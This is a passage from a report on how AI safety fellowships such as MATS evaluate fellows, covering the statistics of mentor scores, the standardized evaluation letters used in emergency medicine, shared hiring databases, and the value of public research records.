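MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests this with principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain most of the variation in a set of scores. The first factor would explain about 25% of the variation if mentors' four scores were unrelated, and all of it if the scores reflected only one overall opinion. It explained 60–69%, depending on the cohort, and all four scores contributed to it about equally. The typical correlation between any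 two scores must therefore be about 0.5 to 0.6.

The separate scores add little to the average, but they aren't completely redundant, since a second factor explained another 21–23% of the variation. With only 76 to 106 fellows per cohort, it's hard to tell what that factor represents, and the analysis includes a sensible caution against reading much into it.

The analysis attributes the pattern to a halo effect, where a good general impression of someone raises every score. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who are good at research may also learn about AI safety faster, and the scores alone can't separate the two. They also don't show how the proposed standard evaluation would perform, because it would cover independence and communication, which MATS's four scores don't measure directly. Mentors would probably find it easier to distinguish these qualities if they had to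 give examples, such as an experiment the fellow designed without help.

Employers would also need to know what a normal score is. From Summer 2024 to Winter 2026, the average rating in each cohort was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. A 7.5 is therefore close to average, although it might look impressive on its own. The share of fellows with an average of at least 8 rose from 25% in Summer 2025 to 40% in Winter 2026, which could mean the fellows were better or the mentors were more generous.

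The wording of the question matters too. In Summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how enthusiastic they were for their fellows to continue their research, and mentors answered at least 7 out of 10 for 94% of fellows. Those answers can identify the few fellows whose mentors have doubts, but they help little in comparing the rest. The later ratings are more spread out. In Winter 2026, a quarter of fellows scored 6.75 or less and another quarter scored 8.25 or more.

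Mentors' ratings probably contain some information that an employer couldn't learn from a CV. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict the ratings from fellows' applications, including coding test results, education and, for the two later cohorts, a score for previous publications. The applications explained 8% of the variation in Winter 2025, 34% in Summer 2025 and 26% in Winter 2026, so most of it must come from something else. Some of the rest presumably reflects how fellows worked, and some reflects the mentor's mood, standards or luck with the project. To find out how much is useful, MATS would have to compare the ratings with how well fellows did in later jobs.

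MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* provides a little evidence on references. In Winter 2026, fellows who had applied with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation got an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning did worse than those without one, at 7.18 against 7.67. This fits the interviewees' preference for references from within the field. But knowing that an applicant had a referee at a safety organisation didn't improve predictions once the analysis took account of MATS's own review scores. The analysis also covered only who the referees were, not what they wrote.

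Even a well-designed evaluation would be imperfect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, points out that the best methods of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance.

### Standard evaluations in medicine

Emergency medicine in the United States has used standard evaluations for about 30 years. Medical students who want to train in the specialty get a Standardized Letter of Evaluation from the doctors who supervised them on a hospital placement. The form ranks students in thirds on seven qualities and places them overall in the top 10% or the top, middle or bottom third, so readers don't have to interpret an unexplained score such as 7.5.

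Selection committees read standardized letters of evaluation faster than ordinary references and agree more about what they mean, according to *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation*. Training program directors often treat these letters as the most important part of an application.

Supervisors still write generous evaluations when they use standard forms. *A Comparison of Standardized Letters of Evaluation for Emergency Medicine Residency Applicants* cites a survey in which most writers admitted they didn't strictly follow the guidelines, because they feared a weak evaluation could keep the student from getting a place. *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* notes that less experienced writers are more likely to inflate scores, and that there is no standard training for them.

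Fellowships could have more trouble with inflated ratings than hospitals do. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so a typical mentor supervises very few people and can't easily say whether someone is in the top third. An experienced mentor like Nanda can judge this much better. In medicine, program directors trust letters written by a group more than letters from one person. MATS could similarly have its research managers, who meet many fellows, complete the form with the mentor.

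### Has any program adopted this?

No fellowship appears to have announced in 2026 that every fellow will leave with a standard evaluation to show employers. MATS has most of what it would need to provide one. It collects mentors' ratings and uses their endorsements to help decide who gets the extension. According to its FAQ, it also sends applicants' referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for letters, but this form is for choosing fellows, not for helping them find jobs afterwards.

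The closest project is Talent Commons, a shared database that Kairos is building. Organisations would contribute information about their applicants and participants, with their consent, and anyone hiring could search it. Organisations now share this information through informal referrals, one-off requests and spreadsheets in a dozen formats, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, by Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation. The summer 2026 pilot involved MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programs.

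Kairos hasn't said whether the database will include mentors' evaluations. It promises that candidates can always see everything on their profile, add to it, or leave the system. This is fair to candidates and would let them challenge mistakes, but mentors may be less frank about a fellow who will read their evaluation.

Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertised for people to assess more than 10,000 applications for AI safety jobs through interviews, code reviews, CV screening and calls to referees. In a code review, someone other than the mentor directly examines something the candidate made, which doesn't have to be public.

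A shared system would become more useful as the field grows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, far too many for employers to know all their mentors. If each evaluation took half an hour, mentors would spend a total of 1,000 to 1,250 hours a year on them. That is about as many hours as two or three MATS fellows work in a twelve-week program, which seems a small commitment if employers use the results.

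### Work that nobody else can see

A private evaluation can't help other researchers check a result or build on it. Outsiders could find the faults in the LASR Labs team's altered models only because the team had released the models. If the team had kept them private and its mentor had written a glowing evaluation, the fellows might have done just as well in the job market, but nobody else could have used the models that worked.

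Private evaluations also give one person a lot of influence over a fellow's career. A fellow who fell out with a mentor, or whose mentor is unknown to employers, could do excellent work and get little credit for it. An employer who has never heard of the mentor can still judge a public paper or codebase.

For most projects, a program could ask for a mentor's evaluation and a public record, such as the code and two pages on what the fellow tried. The record would take much less time than a conference paper and would let someone else repeat the experiment. It wouldn't suit a security fellow who has to wait for a software fix before publishing, so for several months the mentor's evaluation might be the only evidence of that work an employer could see.
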